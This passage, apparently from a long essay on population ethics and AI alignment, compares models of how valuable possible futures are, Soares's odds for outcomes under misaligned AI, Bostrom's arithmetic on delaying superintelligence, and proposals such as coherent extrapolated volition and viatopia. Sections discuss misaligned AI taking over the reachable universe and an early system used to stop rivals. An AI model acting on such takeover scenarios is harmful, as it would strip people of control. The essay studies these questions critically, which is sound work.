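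| Independent and averaged | 69% | 62% |

Some correlation between the factors seems likely, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle other moral questions better too. The number of factors also matters. By the stricter benchmark, about 16 percent of futures are mostly great if there are two independent factors, but only about 0.08 percent if there are ten.

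The most important choice is whether to multiply the factors or average them, because averaging lets a high score make up for a low one. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying with the example of someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. They think this person's well-being may be closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, but it only shows that one serious problem can greatly reduce well-being. If we multiplied the factors, someone with a health score near zero would have a life worth almost nothing, and many people with terrible health would disagree. The second row of the table is probably closer to ordinary experience. On those assumptions, mostly-great futures are still uncommon, but the average future is worth about 29 percent of the best one, compared with 5 percent in the original model.

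### The best use of a galaxy

The product model only illustrates how futures might fall short. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more systematically, by examining different ways that value could grow with resources. On a linear view, value grows in proportion to resources. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, since people could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Common-sense utopia, confined to one of roughly 10^22 stars, would achieve far less.

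Even if people settled every galaxy, they could miss most of the achievable value. On a linear view, the best future puts all resources to their single most valuable use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value that different uses produce from the same resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that a few uses account for a large share of the total. Suppose the best use of a galaxy is worth 1,000 and an ordinary happy civilisation there is worth 1. If people gave 1 percent of the galaxies to the best use and filled the rest with ordinary happy civilisations, they would achieve only about 1.1 percent of the possible value. If an ordinary happy civilisation were worth 700 instead, they would achieve about 70 percent.

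The argument depends on how much better the best use of resources is than the uses people would choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes are all fat-tailed. But a famous paper gets cited partly because it is already famous, and nothing similar would make one happy life a thousand times better than another. People's reports of their best experiences are more relevant, but they are weak evidence of how good experiences could become. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that the vast majority of possible uses of resources are probably worth almost nothing. This is surely true, but people wouldn't choose among those uses at random.

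They add that if we are unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail, it has one in expectation. This depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the best use has a 90 percent chance of being twice as good as an ordinary one and a 10 percent chance of being 1,000 times as good. If we fix the value of an ordinary use at 1, the best use is worth about 102 on average, so an ordinary use seems to capture about 1 percent of the best. If we instead fix the value of the best use at 1, an ordinary use captures about 45 percent of it on average. The probabilities are the same, so uncertainty supports their conclusion only if there is a reason to choose the first unit.

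### Views with a ceiling

Linear views imply that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be vastly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd, which is a reason to think value has an upper limit. If the limit is low enough, common-sense utopia might be nearly as good as any future could be. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with a limit are fussy too.

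The limit might apply to the value of the whole universe. If the universe is as large as leading theories suggest, it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Suppose there are already a million, each as good as our best feasible future, and that n such civilisations give the universe a value of n / (n + 1,000,000). Adding our best future would raise the total by about 0.00000025, and adding a future half as good would raise it by almost exactly half as much. The curve flattens eventually, but the part our future covers is so short that it is practically straight, so the view is as fussy as a linear one. This conclusion depends on the other civilisations existing, because in an otherwise empty universe our own future could take the total close to the limit.

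The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what happens elsewhere. This leads to strange choices. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Plan A adds 5 in either case, for a total of 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and nothing if it is worth 10, for a total of 16 or 10. Plan B gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. But if no difference can count for more than 6, plan A counts for 5 and plan B for an average of only 3, so plan A is preferred.

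Someone willing to accept this still has to decide how to combine good and bad things. They could apply the limit to each separately and then subtract, or subtract first and then apply the limit. Suppose x good star systems are worth x / (x + 1), so that one common-sense utopia scores 0.5 and nothing can score more than 1. Bad star systems count in the same way with a minus sign. For a civilisation that fills 10^22 star systems, the two methods give very different results:

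| Bad star systems | Limits applied separately | Limit applied after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 1 | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10 | 0.09 | almost 1 |
| A tenth of them | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| Exactly half | 0 | 0 |

If good and bad things have separate limits on their value, a single bad star system is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. One part in 10^22 of today's world wealth of $400 trillion would be about four millionths of a cent. (*No Easy Eutopia* gives less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which is much too small.) The view is even fussier if bad things have no lower limit. But with a lower limit, someone in a world already full of suffering could justify adding any amount more for a little extra happiness.

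Subtracting first gives the only kind of easygoing view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find. They object that it can make tiny changes matter far too much. If exactly half the star systems are bad and one changes from bad to good, the value jumps from 0 to about 0.67. The view could also favour extinction. If the best future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the worst future −10,000, then a chance of the worst greater than about 1 in 10,000 makes extinction the better option, even if the best future is otherwise certain.

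These are serious problems, but on linear views a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed wonderful world, which is just as hard to accept. If we ruled out every view with an absurd implication, there might be none left. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give little attention to views on which value grows ever more slowly without reaching a limit, because they think these combine the faults of the other kinds. On such views, size can matter much less. If one star is worth 1 and each doubling adds 1 more, 10^22 stars are worth about 74 and the 100 billion stars of the Milky Way about 37.5. An ideal society that never left our galaxy would barely count as mostly great, and common-sense utopia around one star would score only about 0.014 (1/74).

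### A ceiling that rewards variety

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill proposes a different kind of limit, though he doesn't claim people should accept it outright. He compares possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel lit by many small lamps. Each good experience brightens its own spot on the wheel and the area around it, but near-copies add less and less. In a simplified version with nine kinds of experience, a world with endless copies of one excellent life is always worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full version, each experience brightens only a tiny area, so the world of copies would do much worse.

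Common-sense utopia has many cultures, but its people would presumably have human brains. If most valuable kinds of experience need other sorts of mind, most of them would never occur there. This view may therefore be fussy about variety, although sheer numbers add much less value under it. Good and bad experiences count separately, but value grows almost in proportion to well-being until there are a great many similar experiences. A single bad star system should therefore reduce value much less than it does in the table.

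*The Reified Referent* quotes an objection from the philosopher Elliott Thornley that "no one benefits from this variety". MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about how well off each person is. The reply succeeds only if a pattern can be good without being good for anybody.

### If you don't know which view is right

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal probability to three views. The first has no limits on value, the second limits both good and bad, and the third limits only good. They use these illustrative values:

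| Future | No limits | Both limited | Only good limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging across each row gives common-sense utopia a value of about 0.53, which makes it mostly great. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out an odd consequence. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. On this method, this discovery should have reduced the weight of the view without limits to less than a billionth of what it was, just because more value turned out to be possible.

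The paper also matches the views in pairs. On the first and third views, twice as much suffering is always twice as bad, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. This requires multiplying everything in the first column by 10,000. The best future already has the same value on the second and third views. With the same probabilities, common-sense utopia is then worth about 0.03 percent of the best feasible future.

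The choice of method can also reverse practical advice. A cautious plan offers a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of eutopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan offers a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If we give every view the same difference in value between extinction and the best future, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. If we match the views in pairs, it is about ten times as good as the cautious plan. If we instead put the views on a common scale by how widely their values vary across possible futures, the cautious plan is slightly better.

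Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the more plausible methods give extra weight to views that set no upper limit on value, and so tend to be fussy. But they acknowledge a possible reply. Before knowing how large the universe is, someone who held such a view would want it to have the most influence in worlds where far more value was possible than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. The view should then have little influence in our world. So moral uncertainty gives some support to fussiness, but far too little to determine whether common-sense utopia is worth 53 percent or 0.03 percent of the best future.

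### Objections to the measure

In common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people would live in freedom and joy. Its value of 0.0001 is small only because the best feasible future is so much larger or better. If astronomers found that people could reach twice as many galaxies, common-sense utopia's score would halve on a linear view, though nobody's life there would be any worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such futures "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". Anyone who hears only the fraction could easily think that little would be lost by risking that world for a better one.

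*Optimization and its Discontents*, from the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people who build AI, rejects the idea that a theorist can work out which future is best. It criticizes the Saturation View and the wider study of how to rank populations, but much of the criticism also applies to *No Easy Eutopia*. Like Mill, the institute thinks people learn what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results. It also cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A ranking made now would leave out whatever people come to value later.

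MacAskill accepts much of this, since he warns against committing to any one vision of the future. He and Moorhouse can argue that near-best futures are rare without knowing what those futures contain. But they need some idea of how much better undiscovered goods are than familiar ones, and Popper's point makes any such estimate doubtful. His point doesn't rule out comparing futures, and the Cosmos Institute agrees that some would be much better than others.

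The measure also assumes that for any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a very substantive assumption. Someone might prefer common-sense utopia to any gamble with less than a 20 percent chance of the best feasible future, and prefer the gamble if the chance is above 80 percent. In between, she can't say that either is better. She doesn't think they are equally good, because raising the chance from 50 to 51 percent wouldn't make her prefer the gamble. Her uncertainty needn't come from ignorance, since she might feel the same after hearing every detail of both futures. On her view, common-sense utopia has no single value between 0.2 and 0.8, so there is no fact about whether it is mostly great.

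## What follows for the stakes of aligning superintelligent AI?

How much depends on alignment is partly a matter of what people would get without an aligned superintelligence. Soares compares four possibilities:

- People solve every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want.
- People never develop superintelligence.
- Aliens who have solved their own alignment problem take over the part of the universe that people could have reached.
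- People build a superintelligence that isn't aligned.

He sorts the results into seven categories and gives odds that he calls "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". If humans never develop superintelligence and no aliens disturb them, his odds for the first six categories are 10:50:2:5:5:1. These add up to 73, so Strong Utopia gets 10/73, or about 14 percent. The last column of the table gives his estimates once he allows for aliens.

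| Category | Meaning | Humans left alone | Humans who may meet aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
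| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

The columns differ so much because Soares guesses that humans without superintelligence have a 50 percent chance of losing the reachable universe to evolved aliens and a 30 percent chance of losing it to misaligned AI that aliens built. The first column is the better guide for someone who thinks aliens are too rare or too far away to matter. It gives people an 82 percent chance of reaching some kind of utopia.

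His odds don't show how much superintelligence would add, because Weak Utopia has no minimum percentage. A future with 94 percent of the potential value and one with 0.01 percent could both belong there. So the odds could be consistent with his view that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse, even though they seem to conflict with it.

He expects most futures under aliens to be Pretty Good or one of the two kinds of Meh. He thinks misaligned AI would by default produce Unconscious Meh, a universe full of what he calls molecular squiggles. The outcome with aligned superintelligence is good almost by definition, because he assumes that people have solved all the problems of aiming it, so the main disagreement is about misaligned AI.

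### Why misaligned AI might lose nearly everything

Soares expects aliens to do better than misaligned AI because evolution would have shaped them roughly as it shaped us. Many would have lived in societies and come to care about something we recognise. Developers, by contrast, train AI on whatever makes it capable soonest. Soares is 90 percent confident that fewer than one in a hundred randomly chosen superintelligences would be conscious. If consciousness were common in such systems, he would find it plausible that misaligned AI produces good outcomes more often. His pessimism therefore relies partly on a theory of consciousness that he mentions but doesn't set out.

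Yudkowsky gave a more general argument in a 2009 post, *Value is Fragile*. People value many things, and he thinks a future could lose nearly all its worth if the system shaping it left out just one of them. For example, a mind that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might find one superb experience and replay it indefinitely.

A powerful AI would take resources away from any good its goals left out. Suppose it has 90 units of resources to divide among pleasure, friendship and novelty, but cares only about pleasure and friendship. It gives them 45 units each and novelty nothing. If value is the product of the three amounts, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's product model, the result is worth 0, while an equal split would be worth 27,000. If value is the sum, both divisions are worth 90, so neglecting novelty loses no value. How fragile value is therefore depends on how far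 one good can make up for another.

Fragility is also a bigger problem for goals that somebody writes down than for goals a system learns from examples. Image generators rarely leave out the nose when they draw a face, even though nobody gave them a list of its parts. Language models have likewise learned a great deal about what people value from human writing. But a system can learn what people value without pursuing it. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring future is also more likely to run into errors in what it has learned than one that only has to produce a typical example.

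In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant points out that people care a little about creatures too weak to threaten them, and even about what actual cows want. If AI systems cared about humans that much, they might spare us. Yudkowsky's reply, as another participant summarises it, is that human kindness depended on so many accidents that aliens might have a 5 percent chance of sharing it, and AI systems almost none.

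An AI that was only slightly kind to people alive now could give them far more than they could use by leaving humanity one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. But on a linear view, where value is proportional to the resources put to good use, nearly all the achievable value would still be lost if the AI did nothing worthwhile with the other galaxies.

### An AI that does what people want today

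An AI that pursued what people want now would be aligned in an ordinary sense, but people could still miss out on most of the achievable value. The median person in the survey by Hornsey and colleagues wanted to live only to 120, even with eternal youth. A superintelligence that took this answer as literal and final would let that person die at 120, even if they had come to want a longer life. A superintelligence that did the same for people in 1700 might have preserved slavery.

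So there are at least three results to compare: misalignment, alignment to present wishes, and alignment that lets values mature. Suppose misalignment is worth 0 and has a 20 percent chance. Permanent alignment to present wishes has a 40 percent chance, as does alignment that lets values mature, which is worth 1. The expected losses then depend on how good a future built on present wishes would be:

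| Value of a future built on present wishes | Expected loss from misalignment | Expected loss from alignment to present wishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Misalignment would lose five times as much value as settling for present wishes if those wishes would achieve nine tenths of what is possible. If they would achieve only a hundredth, settling for them would lose twice as much as misalignment. The better the future could be, the worse both mistakes are, but the loss from settling for present wishes grows by a larger factor.

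*P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* takes this further and concludes that a future based on normal human values adds hardly anything to the expected value of the future, compared with utopia. One reader objected that the comparison allowed this future only 10 billion humans per star, which is fewer than forecasters expect the Earth to support without superintelligence. The objection is fair, since people with ordinary values and very advanced technology could presumably support a larger population. The gap between the two futures may be large, but much of the gap in the post came from its assumed population.

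The boundary between present wishes and mature values isn't sharp, because many people already want to learn and to correct their mistakes. An AI that respected this wish would leave room for their other wishes to change. The danger comes from treating people's present wishes as final, which Soares also wants to avoid. He says an aligned AI might set up some guardrails and then hand many of the choices about the future back to people.

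*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* criticises the common view that superintelligence will go either perfectly or disastrously, depending only on alignment. That criticism is right if aligning AI to present wishes can waste most of the achievable value. A company whose AI followed its instructions perfectly would still have to decide what to ask for.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill separates the two ways of losing value with a simple formula:

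expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value if we survive

"Surviving" means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so a takeover by misaligned AI usually counts as a failure to survive. A future permanently built on people's present wishes counts as surviving without flourishing much, with a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill thinks humanity has a more than 80 percent chance of surviving, but he expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 percent of the possible value. The table compares his estimates with those of someone who agrees with him about flourishing but thinks humanity has only a 5 percent chance of surviving.

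| | MacAskill's figures | A pessimist about survival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving | 80% | 5% |
| Value if we survive | 10% | 10% |
| Expected value | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Gain from making survival certain | 0.02 | 0.095 |
| Gain from making a surviving future ideal | 0.72 | 0.045 |

On MacAskill's figures, there is 36 times as much to gain from flourishing as from survival. On the pessimist's figures, there is about twice as much to gain from survival as from flourishing. Both think a surviving civilisation would waste 90 percent of its potential, so their priorities differ only because they estimate different risks of catastrophe. In general, adding one percentage point to the lower of the two factors, survival or flourishing, does more good than adding one to the higher.

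That assumes a point of survival and a point of flourishing are equally hard to gain, which is probably false. On MacAskill's figures, a point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as a point of survival. If gaining it took ten times as much work, people should still work on survival. MacAskill sees this as the best argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

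He also warns that the formula may overrate attempts to prevent extinction. A world that only just avoids a catastrophe is likely to be badly coordinated, so we should expect it to flourish less afterwards than other worlds. If such worlds achieved 5 percent of the possible value instead of 10, saving them would be worth half as much. Most people also already have strong reasons to prevent a disaster that would kill them, while far fewer are working on how good a surviving future will be.

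Alignment research can raise both factors. One area MacAskill finds promising is giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on, as well as making it corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. A corrigible AI helps with survival because people can stop it, but it will also help them carry out a poor plan.

### The price of waiting

*Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than speed. Bostrom agrees that each year's delay in settling the universe loses an extremely large amount of value, because a vast number of happy people could have been alive that year. But he concludes that reducing the risk of losing the future by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

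To see why, suppose a good future would last a billion years and be equally valuable in each of them. Raising the probability of getting that future by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of it, or ten million years. A delay loses only the years that people spend waiting, so any delay shorter than ten million years is worth it if it gains that percentage point. Bostrom says "over" because galaxies will last for many billions of years.

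By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that studies the future of AI, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, this would lose ten billionths of the future. Slowing frontier AI by a year or two would lose one or two billionths.

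On this view, delay itself loses almost no value, so the case for slowing down depends on whether it would reduce the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could increase the risk. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to the military. Computers and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced in a dangerous leap once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. If the chance of that were 1 in 10,000, and a permanent ban would lose most of the achievable value, the pause would need to cut other risks by almost 1 in 10,000 to be worthwhile, which is still a small reduction but far larger than a billionth.

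### What people alive now stand to gain

Bostrom then ignores future generations and asks what would be best for people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have another 40 years to live on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it now gives people longer lives on average than never launching it if:

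(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The formula treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Many people who might accept the gamble would be horrified by the certainty. The formula also assumes that the only alternative to launching now is never launching. Waiting can be better than either, because safety researchers may make progress in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for a range of assumptions. If safety progress reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, a 20 percent risk would drop to 18 percent after one year.

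| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The waits are short because people die while they wait. In the middle column, whenever waiting is worthwhile at all, it is best to launch once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

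Someone who counted future generations would wait far longer. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and that a good future would last a billion years. The best delay is then about 160 years rather than eight months. If other dangers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, the best delay would be about 29 years.

Bostrom finds that a better future gives people alive now more reason to hurry, but that this effect soon levels off. Once life after superintelligence is good enough, the years before it hardly count, and what matters is living to see it. People would have more reason to reach a life 10,000 times as good, but they could still lose it by rushing. In the example with a 20 percent risk, making life afterwards infinitely better would shorten the best wait only from eight months to about five.

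The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant risk of death that gives people 40 more years on average, which means 2.5 percent die each year. But about 62 million of the 8.3 billion people alive die each year, or about 0.75 percent. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are young enough that most of their risk of death is decades away.

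The assumed death rate affects whether slowing AI development is worth it. For people alive now, a two-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 4 percentage points to be worth it at the model's death rate, but by only a little over 1 point at the actual rate. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth a year, the delay reduces it by 3.8 points, which is slightly too little at the model's rate but clearly enough at the actual one. A ten-year delay would reduce the risk to 7 percent and would also be worth it at the actual rate, but not at the model's. These figures assume that people would use the time to make AI safer. If they didn't, tens of millions would die each year without treatments they might have had.

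Timing also affects how much a pause achieves. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then test that system directly. He therefore often favours reaching that stage quickly, then waiting a few months or years before using the system widely. An earlier pause of a year or two could use up people's patience before a pause would be most valuable. But his plan requires developers to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing.

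People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than healthy young people, who have more time to wait. Bostrom says giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier date. But many old people would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake.

Bostrom doesn't present any of this as a policy recommendation, and he leaves the interests of future generations for another paper. According to a reply in the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, concern for existing people may be only one part of a more plausible moral view, and is worth studying separately for that reason. Anyone who also gives some weight to future generations should favour a longer delay than the table shows, provided the delay makes AI safer.

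### Can such large stakes be trusted?

When the possible gain is enormous, even a tiny chance of it can seem to outweigh everything else. Suppose the future could contain 10^30 happy lives. A project with a one in 10^18 chance of saving that future would be worth a trillion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. Someone could defend almost any project this way, because nobody can show that the project's chance of success is lower than one in 10^18.

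The case for alignment doesn't depend on such reasoning if the risk from misaligned AI is at all substantial. With 8.3 billion people alive, reducing the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 83 million lives in expectation, more than the number of people who die in a year. If 10,000 researchers achieved this together, each one's share would be 8,300 lives, which many people would consider a good career even without taking distant galaxies into account.

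The argument about flourishing relies much more on future people. *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (Plant, 2023), a review of MacAskill's earlier book, objects that people in the far future are hypothetical. Whether they ever exist depends on what we do, and Plant doubts that we can harm people who never exist, any more than we can harm James Bond. Our actions also affect who is born. If one policy leads to Angela's birth and another to Bob's, neither policy makes Angela's or Bob's life better than it would otherwise have been.

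If Plant is right, a trillion possible people never living may be no loss at all, and filling billions of galaxies matters much less. But a misaligned superintelligence could still kill everyone alive today. People who might live for 1,400 years also have a personal interest in how good those years are, so some of the argument about flourishing still holds. MacAskill would reply that it is better for the world if a happier person exists, even if it isn't better for that person, and philosophers disagree deeply about whether he is right.

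Plant also doubts that anyone can steer the far future. Even if early campaigners ended slavery 300 years sooner than it otherwise would have ended, he says, their effect was disappointingly short compared with the million years MacAskill has in mind. This is a serious problem for plans to improve a distant civilisation's values, but less of one for preventing extinction, because extinction is irreversible. A superintelligence that permanently enforced present wishes would also be a new way to lock in the future, but nobody has shown that such control could last a million years.

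The future might also be bad on balance. MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should get between 4 and 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. If happiness and suffering were equally intense, a weight of 4 would make a future worse than nothing when more than a fifth of all experience was suffering. With a weight of 10, the threshold would be one eleventh. If the future would be that bad, making survival more likely would do harm unless people could also improve it. MacAskill expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and he thinks that working towards the best futures is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering. But he says he is far from certain.

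A promised utopia can also make people reckless. If the future is worth 10^20 times as much as the present, then in expected value it is worth destroying everything of value today to raise the chance of that future by one in a billion. A government or company that believed this could excuse almost anything, and it would probably be the one estimating its own chances of success. Soares's "easy" version of alignment, for example, would let people use one of the first very capable systems to stop others from building dangerous AI. Whoever controlled that system would have enormous power over everyone else, and would find that power easy to justify if they believed the alternative was a dead universe.

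Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic gives developers no excuse to hurry, since a year's delay would lose only a billionth of the future. But people could use the same arithmetic to defend a police state that enforced the delay, and Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a turn towards totalitarianism. MacAskill says his argument doesn't require anyone to maximise the good by whatever means, or to abandon common sense when abstract reasoning recommends something that seems harmful. Someone who accepts that limit can still give up a career, a fortune or ten years of faster progress for the sake of the future, but can't force that choice on other people, however large they calculate the benefit to be.

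## How can anyone aim at value that they cannot yet describe?

An AI that permanently enforced people's present wishes could waste most of the achievable value, but one free to revise its goals might do no better, because most changes aren't improvements. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on an AI alignment website, notes that an AI couldn't even safely adopt whatever people will believe in a thousand years, since by then they might have altered their brains to feel bliss and care about nothing else. Several writers have therefore proposed aiming at a good way of finding out what is valuable, and leaving the answer open.

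### What people would want if they knew more

In Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would give him what he asked for but not what he wanted. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same reasoning to everyone alive and to much harder questions. An AI would model each person's mind in detail and predict what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish they were, and had developed alongside everyone else. It would then act on the predicted wishes that people share.

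Some predictions of what people would want deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky calls a wish "spread" if it is hard to predict, "muddled" if it contradicts itself, and "distant" if it would be hard to explain to the person as they are today. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He also wanted the AI to act more readily on warnings than on recommendations. If there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should stop people destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake. This precaution is sensible, but it would also make the AI slow to promote art that people today can't appreciate.

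He soon decided that such rules might belong in the society people eventually chose rather than in the AI's first program. That program's main job would be to work out what humanity would want to replace it with.

CEV counts only people who are alive now. Arbital argues that if these people would, on reflection, want to count animals or the dead, the AI will discover this, whereas counting animals from the start could be a permanent mistake. The same argument would allow the developers to count only themselves. Arbital answers that other people can object to the project and animals can't, but this supports including other people to avoid conflict more than it shows that excluding animals is fair. One commenter lists several alternative rules, such as weighting people by their present influence, and doubts that equal weights would keep the peace. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence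 of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

If people's wishes don't converge on some subject, the AI should leave that subject alone. Nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. If their wishes converged on nothing, the programmers would probably have defined the process badly, and the AI should shut down safely.

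People could also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky admits that 80 percent of people might agree to let anyone with a computer create conscious minds and torture them. Arbital's later version accepts or rejects the whole result based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If it rejects the result, the AI tries again without any part of people's wishes that would mean ignoring everyone else if that part had power. If the second result is also rejected, the AI shuts down.

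Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the result and answer only yes or no. But he asks whether "the past [should] have a veto over the future". Most American abolitionists of 1800, if shown the country in 2000, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge might reject moral progress in the same way, but has to see the result to catch a disaster.

### Stopping somewhere good on the way

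MacAskill and Ord have suggested a "long reflection", in which people would first make the world safe from catastrophe, then debate what the best society would be before making irreversible choices. Because people would actually hold the debate, nobody would have to trust an AI's prediction of how it would end. But somebody would have to stop impatient people from claiming distant galaxies in the meantime, and anyone powerful enough to do that could also end the debate.

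MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. A viatopia is an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. Some of the conditions he provisionally lists are useful for almost any aim: wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. Others should help people choose well. They include keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, letting better arguments win over time, and making the arrangement hard to overturn.

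Keeping options open can conflict with making institutions hard to overturn. MacAskill told Rob Wiblin in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026) that the US Constitutional Convention is a useful model, because it set up a process that allowed experiments instead of fixing a particular outcome. But the Constitution protected the slave trade until 1808, and Americans abolished slavery only after a civil war. A process can include serious moral mistakes, especially about whose interests count.

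It would also be hard to tell whether a society had become a viatopia. According to a footnote in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, a society qualifies only if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. MacAskill now thinks a future in which humanity survives is worth 5 to 10 percent of that outcome on average, so a viatopia would need at least five times as much expected value. The listed conditions seem likely to help, but nobody can say whether they would help that much.

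Competitive markets could let people's choices shape the future without anyone first describing what is valuable, but they don't guarantee a good outcome. Governments would have to keep any company from dominating and tax harms to third parties, such as pollution. Economists have shown only that competitive markets without such failures reach an outcome where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. That could be true even if one person owned nearly everything and eight billion others were miserable. Redistributing wealth first could lead to a much fairer outcome, but that outcome would depend heavily on a political decision about who gets what.

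Markets would also let people try many ways of living without anyone's permission, which is an advantage if nobody knows which way is best. But markets respond to what buyers want now, so they would give little weight to people who don't exist yet, or to digital servants designed never to ask for pay.

### Would people come to agree?

All these plans would work better if people who reflected for longer came to agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether they would. It follows *No Easy Eutopia*, which argued that few futures come close to the best. People can still hit a narrow target. Engineers found the very few ways of shaping metal that make an aeroplane, for example. But they were all trying to build something that flew, and people may not share an aim in ethics.

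People already agree that health and wealth are good, but once everyone has plenty of both, the best life will look very different under rival theories of well-being. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk in which two people who start together are still close after ten metres, whichever way they went, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Moral progress so far also owes a lot to victims who organised and protested, which chickens can't do and digital servants wouldn't do if they were content.

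If moral realists are right, people could still be indifferent to the moral truth, or avoid learning it because it is inconvenient. If realists are wrong, it is hard to see why everyone would reach the same conclusions on reflection. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would have to choose the best experience from a vast number that nobody has ever had. This is a strong argument against exact agreement, but someone who thinks a happy, free and varied world would already be nearly ideal doesn't need people to agree exactly. For everyone else, CEV might prevent disasters that nearly all people would reject but do little to find the best future.

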